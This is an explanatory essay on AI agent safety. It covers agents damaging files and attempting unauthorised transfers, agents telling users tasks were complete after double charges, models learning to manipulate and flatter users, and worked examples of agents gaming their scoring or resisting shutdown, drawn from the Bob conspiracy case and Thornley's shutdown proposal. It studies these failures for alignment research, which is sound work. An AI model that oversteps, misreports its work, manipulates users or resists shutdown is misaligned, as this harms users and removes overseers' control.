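*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses users' reports of agents damaging their files. Deletions, including those of entire drives and home directories, made up 39% of the reports, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Recovery took substantial effort in 29%. Among the reports that made clear when the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed immediately and 10% only later. People are more likely to report damage than uneventful sessions, so these figures describe the kinds of harm that occur, not how often agents cause harm.

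A controlled test gives a better idea of how often side effects occur. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, often while appearing to complete the task. That figure is the worst result, not the average. It also measures side effects in general rather than irreversible ones, since many such changes are easy to undo.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should hold back. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but a single change in the second makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, the instruction may lack a necessary detail, or a tool for checking authorisation may be missing. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the first task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the second, so an agent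 that always acts or always refuses scores nothing.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were no more careful with tasks that would change files, bookings or accounts, where they held back correctly 58.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% on tasks that asked only for information.

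Some of the failures are clear examples of ignoring option value. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled first and noticed the contradiction afterwards. Looking for a replacement flight first would have taken one search and kept the old booking available, much like the landowner's decision to wait. In another case, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented it. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's result and continued anyway.

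These results don't justify ranking the companies' models by safety. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. The models in *AGENTABSTAIN* are older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. The overview gives no figure for this, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap has closed.

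### When waiting for news doesn't work

The landowner knew that the news would arrive before the second period, but an agent using online services often has no such guarantee. If a request to charge a customer times out, the charge may have failed, or it may have gone through without a reply. Trying again could charge the customer twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) examined how agents handle this in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models.

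When the leading models were told to do everything exactly once and could look up what had happened, they repeated an action in only 0.5% of episodes where its confirmation was lost. When the original request was delayed instead, duplicates occurred in 56% of episodes, because the agent checked, found no charge and tried again before the first request arrived. When the network itself delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes.

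Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one charge unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. However long the agent waits before retrying, the original request might still arrive afterward. Changing the services to accept *idempotency keys* helped. An idempotency key is a label attached to a request, and a service that has already carried out a request with that label won't carry it out again. When every relevant service accepted these keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

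Li's scoring depends on the trajectory, so a double charge that the agent later refunds still counts as a duplicate. In 90% of the episodes with duplicates, agents told the user that the task was complete. A penalty for double charges would give an agent a reason to be careful, but the agent still wouldn't know whether a request was in transit. For this kind of harm, making the action safe to repeat seems more useful than refining the objective.

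### Undoing a mistake can erase someone else's work

A backup doesn't always make an edit harmless, because other people may keep working after the agent makes its change. Suppose an agent edits one paragraph of a shared document by mistake, and a colleague then improves another. Restoring the whole file from the agent's earlier copy removes both the mistake and the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried this with four small text files. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's later work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added, and left the database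 looking exactly as it had at the start. Because the tests used so few files, all of them artificial, they illustrate a problem but can't show how often it occurs.

The case shows why the ability to return to the starting state is a poor definition of reversibility. Under the starting-state baseline, the full restoration counts as perfect even though it destroys the colleague's afternoon of work. The agent should instead aim for the document as it would be if the agent had never touched it, which includes the colleague's paragraph. This is the inaction baseline. Its tendency to cause offsetting was a fault in the vase example, but here offsetting repairs the damage. It would therefore make sense to use the stepwise baseline to discourage new damage and the inaction baseline to guide the clean-up.

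Even the inaction baseline gives no clear answer when the agent and the colleague have both edited the same line, because the colleague may have been responding to the agent's mistake. The file doesn't show what the colleague would have written otherwise, so it is better for the agent to ask than to guess.

OpenAI has started to train and test agents on this problem. The evaluation in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) requires an agent to undo its own changes after a long task while leaving the user's changes alone.

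| Model | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on a separate test of avoiding accidental destruction, so cleaning up selectively appears to be much harder than avoiding damage. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the clean-up test, so its scores are not failure rates for everyday use. An owner who lets an agent work on a shared drive because they assume it can always undo its mistakes should check how undoing them would affect other people's files.

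## Can an agent score better by changing the standard it is judged by?

Yes, if its actions can move the standard and the objective doesn't charge enough for moving it. The simplest case needs no human judge. Suppose a designer scores an agent on its progress, so that the reference point is always the level the agent has just reached. A rise from 0 to 10 earns 10 points, and a fall back to 0 costs λ times as much. The round trip scores

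10 − 10λ.

If losses and gains weigh the same (λ = 1), the trip scores 0. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of λ = 2.25, it scores −12.5. If the designer ignores losses (λ = 0), it scores +10, and the agent can collect points forever by repeating the trip.

Loss aversion stops an agent from gaining through this loop, but it can also deter the agent from accepting a temporary loss for a larger gain. Suppose an agent at 10 has to drop to 0 before it can reach 15. With losses weighted by λ = 2.25, the total score is −22.5 + 15 = −7.5, so the agent stays at 10 even though it would have ended up 5 higher. λ = 1 is the only value at which the total depends solely on where the agent starts and finishes.

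Even with loss aversion, an agent can raise its score by repeatedly rising and falling if small gains count disproportionately. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, a single rise of 10 is worth 7.6, but ten rises of 1 are worth 10, because the reference point moves up after each one. A single fall of 10 subtracts 17.1. An agent that climbs the same distance in 1,000 equal steps adds 17.4, so it gains about 0.3 on every round trip if it falls in one step.

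### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away, which amounts to setting λ to 0. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

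Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in a lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, with an agent moving along a row of squares. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can keep gaining points by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each step back, a step forward and a step back together lose 2 points, as they did before the bonus.

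The general remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. This is *potential-based shaping*. When the agent adds up these bonuses over N steps, everything cancels except γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to nothing, and if the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the end to zero. The other term was fixed before the agent did anything. The bonuses therefore can't change which policy is best.

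The γ in the formula prevents a net gain from the round trip. With γ = 0.9 and a plain difference in potential, the agent would receive 10 at once and lose 10 a step later, when the loss counts for only 9. The formula gives 9 for the rise and −10 for the fall, which counts for −9, so the total is zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer already knows certain facts about how the environment behaves.

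Potential-based shaping helps an agent learn faster, but it can't make the agent prefer one path over another, because the shaping rewards collected along the way cancel out. A designer who wants the colleague's lost afternoon on the shared drive to count needs a reward that doesn't cancel, and then has to check that the agent can't collect more of it by repeating a loop.

### Promising less

An agent can raise its score by lowering its user's expectations. Suppose a user gives an agent 1 point for each hour it finishes ahead of its estimate and takes away 2 for each hour it runs over. The agent expects a job to take three hours. If it says three hours and is right, it scores 0. If it says five hours and finishes in three, it scores 2, although the user gets the same work at the same time.

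This is the gain-loss loop again, with no penalty for the fall. The user's prospects worsen by two hours when the agent gives its forecast and improve by two hours when the job is done. If the user had expected three hours all along, the scoring could penalize the agent for the bad news too. The agent would then lose 4 points for the forecast and gain 2 for finishing early, for a net loss of 2.

That works only if the user had an expectation before the agent gave its forecast. On an unfamiliar job, the user has no earlier expectation to compare with the forecast, so the forecast itself sets the standard. The owner would do better to get the forecast from someone else, or to score the accuracy of the agent's forecasts separately from its speed.

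### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

A forecast changes what the user expects, and an agent that talks to someone for months may also change what they value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a *cognitive state*, θ, to the usual Markov decision process. θ covers the person's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate what the agent does. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

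In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without them turns him back.

| Bob's current state | System shows theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Converted | +100 | −100 |

It seems natural to add up Bob's evaluation of each step at the time it happens. The first exposure then scores −100, because the original Bob hates it, but every later one scores +100.

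| Number of steps | Always show theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

If the run lasts three steps or more, the system scores higher by converting Bob, and each further step adds 90 to the advantage over not converting him. If the run never ends and later rewards are discounted, converting him scores higher whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.55, which is far below the values designers normally use.

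Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back after switching from one to the other. If the changed person would give a higher average score per step than the unchanged one, a system that looks far enough ahead will bring about the change. The initial loss happens only once, so the higher average eventually outweighs it.

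Concluding from these scores that Bob is better off converted assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. If the original Bob had known how the scores would be used, he could have rated the first exposure at −1,000, which would have put off his conversion until the horizon reached 13 steps. The converted Bob could then have raised his own ratings in response, and the two could have kept exaggerating indefinitely. Because the sum depends on which version exaggerates more, it is a poor reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

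### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of a person evaluates each step.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | Converted | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Converted, even in a one-step run | Ignores every earlier objection |
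| Initial | Bob's at the start, applied to every step | Left alone, unless he starts out converted | Locks in the views he began with |
| Natural-shift | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Left alone | Can't help him improve on that course |
| Constrained | Bob's at each moment, if his views develop as they would have anyway | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Bob's now, for the next step only | Left alone, unless he starts out converted | Misses delayed harm |
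| Privileged | That of a version the designer picks | Depends on the pick | The designer has to know who is right |
| Pareto with unanimous approval | That of every version Bob could become | Left alone | One dissenting version can block any help |

The choice of standard matters a lot even in a three-step run. Three exposures score +100 if each is judged by Bob's standard at the time, −300 by his initial standard, and +300 by his final one.

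Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses something like the real-time objective, since people click on what they want at that moment. Asking people to rate a chatbot's answer after they have read it is closer to the final objective, because the answer may already have changed their minds. Learning a model of someone's preferences once and then training on it resembles the initial objective.

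Always judging the system by the initial standard means it gains nothing by producing a more generous judge, but it also leads to *lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him theories and will bring him back if he drifts away from them. Asking for his preferences again every few months may not help, because if he has seen nothing else, he will probably ask for more of the same.

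The initial standard can also give a system an incentive to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition urges him to write, and keeps urging him after he becomes miserable. The natural-shift objective leads to the same mistake, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition and never tested it.

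In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standard, the score rises from −1 to 0. By his new standard, it is −5, because he is still short of his target and is now worried about it as well.

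Unanimous approval is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no version can be made better off without making another worse off. This prevents the harm to Bob and to Derek, but it lets a single unreasonable version of a person veto help that all the others want.

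Shortening the system's horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only two steps ahead won't convert Bob from his original state, which is part of the appeal of MONA's step-by-step training. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses it where a more far-sighted one would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon, however, might let the system learn to make viewers addicted because that raises its score.

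### Adding the person to the state

Six of these objectives are ordinary utility functions over trajectories, and the constrained and unanimous ones add a condition on which policies the system may follow. Scoring trajectories therefore leaves the problem open, and so does enlarging the state. A designer can include Bob's cognitive state in the state and write a single reward function that depends on it, but must still choose the reward for showing theories to a converted Bob. Choosing +100 adopts the real-time objective, while choosing −100 sides with the original Bob. As Carroll and colleagues point out, even a record of the whole history doesn't determine which number to pick.

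The formal description of the problem can't settle the choice. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired and +100 once she feels energetic. These and all the other numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the numbers can give both answers.

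These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues made up the numbers, so we can't infer from them how often such conflicts arise. They show that each objective can fail even when we know everything about the person, so better data alone won't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

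More recent work looks for the missing information in how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If someone's later choices reflect more considered views, the system should update. If the person has stopped weighing all the information in front of them, it may be better to keep to their earlier choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that matching a snapshot of someone's preferences risks misrepresenting their longer-term commitments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personal assistants that treat a user's currently inferred preferences as the target. Looking at how preferences change seems like the right approach, because the table of payoffs leaves out how Bob and Diana came to change their minds. But that process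 is hard to observe, and a system that gains from a change has a reason to make the change look considered.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent may also learn its standard while it works, by asking people what they want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when such an agent can influence the answer. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent they ask recommends. A banker's career scores 10 by the banker's standard, and a doctor's career scores 1 by the doctor's standard.

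| What the child knows | Type of learning | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |
| Each parent may say either, with even odds and independently | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |

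A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function it learns depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter. Suppose an agent on the shared drive may delete a file once somebody approves. If it knows which colleague approves everything, its standard is riggable, because it can choose to ask that colleague.

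If an agent's learning process is riggable, the agent may take an action that loses points by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with. It still asks her, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 it would get from the father's answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process allows such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never do.

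They also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The agent lost 0.1 points with each step. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them. Until it asked, it treated each career as 50% likely to be right, so it valued the money at 5 points. It went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the parents' standard. An agent that knew the parents' answer without having to ask would have taken the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

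An agent can manipulate what it learns to want even if it can't change the odds of ending up with each goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will want whichever side it plays to lose. The chance that it will want white to win is still one half, so the learning is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

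Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent learn from what would have happened without its interference. They compare three instructions to maximise a reward specified by a note in an envelope. If the note was written an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If somebody will write the note in an hour's time, the agent can write it itself. If the reward is the one somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging a note doesn't help, because it is no evidence of what that person would have written.

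A serious drawback of the remedy is that the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. This is because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable standard can also be a bad one. Without the system, Derek would have said he wanted to be a poet, and an agent that learned this perfectly would still make him miserable.

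### Ignoring the gains from changing someone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's incentive to change people without specifying what those people should want. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the agent's own reward mechanism.

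The agent then works out what each action would earn if the delicate part stayed on the course it would have taken under some default behaviour, much as an inaction baseline does. This excludes any benefit that comes from changing the delicate part. In Bob's case, the agent would score its actions as if his views had never changed, find that showing him theories scores −100 every time, and do nothing.

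The main example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and scores 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so the short route appears useless and it takes the long one.

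If the person falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent detects this and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the agent can adapt to a change it had no incentive to cause. They tested a version that acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by mistake. It averaged 0.9 out of a possible 1 under a standard that subtracts 11 points for a push. But the method removes the incentive to control the delicate state in either direction, so the agent has no more reason to pull the person out than to push them in. This is a problem for an agent whose job is to help people change, such as a tutor or a therapist.

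Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in the topics they saw, so ordinary training favoured systems that made their tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. It didn't stop the drift, since even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often.

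That leftover drift points to the main weakness of the approach, which is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*. A state is stable if an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to change it harmfully. Suppose the articles that best suit a reader's current views also radicalise the reader. A system whose only objective is to recommend good articles will then radicalise its readers as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include such cases, partly for this reason.

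In practice, the designer also needs a causal model of how recommendations affect beliefs, and has to observe those beliefs at least partly. Experiments alone generally can't identify the required effects over more than one step, although a simulator can. Someone also has to decide which parts of the world are delicate. All of this may be feasible for a reward mechanism on a separate server, but it looks much harder for a person's political views.

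### Do real systems shift their users' judgments?

In an early test, Williams and Carroll (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning to get approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an owner who checked a few dozen ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. Training on user feedback can therefore cause manipulation, though real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones.

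Evidence from real users has since become much stronger. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery) by comparing the responses of 11 leading models with those of people. According to Stanford's account of the work (2026), the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did on general requests for advice and prompts based on Reddit posts. When users described harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed those acts 47% of the time.

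Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, in which people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. A single conversation with the sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. According to the 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. As a possible mechanism, the preprint reports that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. The Decoder reports that giving the model a neutral tone, or telling participants the answer came from an AI, made no difference.

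This is close to what we would expect under the final objective. The answer changes how the user sees the quarrel, and the user then rates the answer from that new point of view. Training on either ratings or return visits would reward the sycophantic answers. The experiments don't show that such training made the 11 models sycophantic, because the researchers didn't train them. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, which may differ from what they did a week later.

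Training can push a model in this direction, though. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user seemed sad. The researchers trained for warmth directly instead of for user approval, so the experiment is evidence of how a friendlier manner affects accuracy but doesn't show how much of that manner comes from user ratings.

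Longer studies are still rare. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, while others used one that drew on their earlier conversations or on their answers to a survey. Personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. Five days is short compared with the months someone might use an assistant, and a change in what people tell an assistant isn't necessarily a change in what they value. But as an assistant learns more about its users, it also learns more about what will please them.

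For companies, the most useful feature of the sycophancy experiments may be that they measured more than the user's rating. Users' satisfaction rose while their willingness to make amends fell, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would have recorded an improvement. To catch this, the company could ask the other person in the quarrel how things turned out, since the assistant has had no chance to flatter them.

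## Can preferences over trajectories keep an agent from resisting shutdown?

An agent that gains by changing its overseer's judgment may also gain by keeping the overseer away from the off switch. In theory, preferences over trajectories can remove that incentive if they leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. In small language models, training has so far weakened the incentive but not removed it.

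### Remaining in control

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people switch it off or change its goals. In the narrow sense Byrnes uses in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a corrigible AI also repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and it doesn't press the switch or persuade anyone else to.

Byrnes argues that accepting shutdown is hard to reconcile with preferences purely about future states, because an agent with such preferences judges a shutdown only by its effect on the world long after its plan ends. It will resist unless it expects the shutdown to lead to a future it prefers, and for many goals staying switched on is more useful. Telling the agent to want whatever future its overseer would want doesn't solve the problem, because it might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to find out exactly what that future is, and then create it.

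An agent that wants humans to end up in control could still take power now and hand it back much later. A preference that "the humans will remain in control" rules this out because it applies to the whole course of events. Byrnes therefore sketches an AI that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and one for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI picks a plan that does well on both. A plan to delete the second score would fit badly with humans remaining in control, so the AI has a reason to keep that score.

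The move from future states to histories had some precedent. One critic recalled that formal papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work began, generally defined utility over whole trajectories. Byrnes also acknowledged in an added note that Armstrong's earlier "indifference" method didn't use a utility function over future states. That method adjusts the utility function so that the agent always expects as much utility from shutting down as from continuing. But Byrnes said such an agent wouldn't repair a broken shutdown switch.

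A more serious objection is that nobody has formally defined "the humans remain in control". Byrnes expects an AI to learn the concept much as people do, from books and videos, but says that how it would behave in strange situations is a hard and open question. The critic suspected that a utility function with the right properties would be very complex, and so unlikely to emerge from training.

The AI's preference for certain outcomes may also override its preference for human control. If the AI takes a weighted average of its two scores, a plan that scores zero for human control can still rank first if it produces enough paperclips. If the AI instead pursues paperclips in some situations and human control in others, then whenever it is pursuing paperclips, it has a reason to edit itself so that it always pursues them.

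Byrnes has since become more cautious. In a later note in the post, he accepts that there are very good reasons to expect powerful AIs to act on preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think we can build one that never does. In a later discussion, he agreed that the proposal lacked a concrete utility function and that someone trying to write one might get stuck.

Another commenter's objection applies even if the AI understands the concept perfectly. Suppose it scores a trajectory at 10 if nobody presses the off switch, 5 if somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and 0 if somebody presses it and the AI stays on. The AI will obey the switch, but it gains 5 points by talking people out of pressing it. Raising the middle score to 10 removes that gain only if the two outcomes are otherwise equal. If staying on also lets the AI finish a task worth 1 point, it again has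 a reason to prevent people from pressing the switch. If shutting down scores slightly higher than staying on with the switch unpressed, it has a reason to get someone to press it.

### No preference between lengths

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents not to make this comparison at all. The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown, and the agent should have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST):

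- It prefers some trajectories to others of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

A POST-agent has a gap in its preferences between early and late shutdown, which differs from indifference. Suppose an agent is writing a legal brief that would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late. An indifferent agent regards the two trajectories as equally good, so raising the late score to 10 makes it prefer the late shutdown. A POST-agent still chooses between early and late shutdown at random, although it prefers a late 10 to a late 9.

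No single utility function U(whole trajectory) can represent these preferences, because giving the early 3 the same utility as both the late 9 and the late 10 would make the utilities of the 9 and the 10 equal. POST therefore needs a separate utility function for each trajectory length.

The traveller who couldn't choose between Rome and Oslo had a gap of this kind, but a large enough bonus would have closed it, whereas no bonus closes the gap under POST. Two theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015 and one by Thornley in 2024, suggest that agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down, but both assume completeness, meaning the absence of such gaps. Like the traveller, a POST-agent can avoid money pumps without filling the gaps.

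### Why the agent wouldn't pay for more time

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between trajectory lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never chooses between two certain lengths. Whatever it does, it should give every length some probability, since an agent that considered one impossible would accept any bet against it. It instead chooses between *lotteries* that include the same lengths with different probabilities.

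The argument then has three steps:

1. With a few further conditions, such as having no cycles in its preferences, a POST-agent has preferences only between lotteries that include the same lengths.
2. A competent agent won't pay to change the odds between results if it has no preference between them. If a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias it.
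3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability from one length to another.

Thornley calls this last property *Neutrality*. More precisely, the agent chooses one option over another if the first is at least as good at every possible length and better at one or more, however likely each length is.

For example, the agent can just write the brief, or it can first spend time on a script that makes a late shutdown more likely, which leaves less time for writing.

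| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just write | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10 |
| Write the script first | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, because the script makes a late shutdown, and so a higher score, more likely. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each shutdown time. Without the script it scores 3 rather than 1 if shutdown is early, and 9 rather than 7 if shutdown is late, so it skips the script and just writes. It would do the same even if the script made a late shutdown 99% likely.

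Neutrality gives no answer when each option is better at a different length. Suppose an agent can earn its owner $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. The first option leads to $1 at either length, while the second leads to $0 after an early shutdown and $3 after a late one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent chooses the option with the larger sum

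u(X | length 1) + u(X | length 2) + …,

where u(X | length 1) is the expected utility of option X if the trajectory has length 1. Here the sums are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. For the brief, they are 12 and 8.

The derivation of Neutrality+ needs more assumptions. The agent's preferences must obey the four standard axioms within each length, be transitive overall, and satisfy a weak form of independence. The designer must also set how much a point at one length counts relative to a point at another, by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable lotteries. The designer can then give early shutdown a small weight, so that the agent plans mostly for a long run.

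The probabilities of the trajectory lengths don't appear in the sum, so the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. It still prepares for the future, but it doesn't use resources to prevent shutdown. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time, energy or computing power that could have gone into the task, and Thornley's argument relies on this. If resistance took no resources, Neutrality wouldn't determine whether the agent resists.

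### Where a neutral agent can still go wrong

Ignoring the odds of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 either way. Working yields $100 on average and stealing only $3, but stealing yields $1 more than working whether shutdown comes early or late. A neutral agent whose utility is its owner's bank balance therefore steals.

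Thornley replies that the agent will at least let its owner shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a good answer for a theft of $2, but retraining can't bring back a file once the agent has deleted the only copy.

A neutral agent may also arrange to resist shutdown before it learns something important. Suppose that half the time it will learn that it has no more useful work, run until the late shutdown and end with $2. The other half of the time, it will learn of a job that would bring its total to $5, but there is an 80% chance that it will be shut down early and end with $2. The agent then ends with an average of $2.50 in the runs that last until the late shutdown.

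Before learning whether there is a job to do, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only if there is one, cutting the chance of shutdown in that case from 80% to 20%. More of the long runs would then include the job, raising their average to $3.33, while the short runs would still end with $2. If the robot is free, the agent builds it, because the sum of the two averages rises from $4.50 to $5.33. If the robot costs $1, the sum falls to $3.33 and the agent doesn't build it. Owners can therefore discourage such schemes by making them expensive, but only if they anticipate them.

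An agent might also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only off switch. Thornley proposes having several switches. Helper agents are a harder problem, as they were for side-effect penalties. According to a reply in the online discussion of the proposal, POST alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents if they help at every trajectory length. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the original agent wouldn't use resources to hide them.

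A neutral robot can still be careful about its own safety. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being destroyed by a car gives the robot a worse trajectory of the same length. The robot can wait for a gap in the traffic to avoid that.

### Training agents to choose at random

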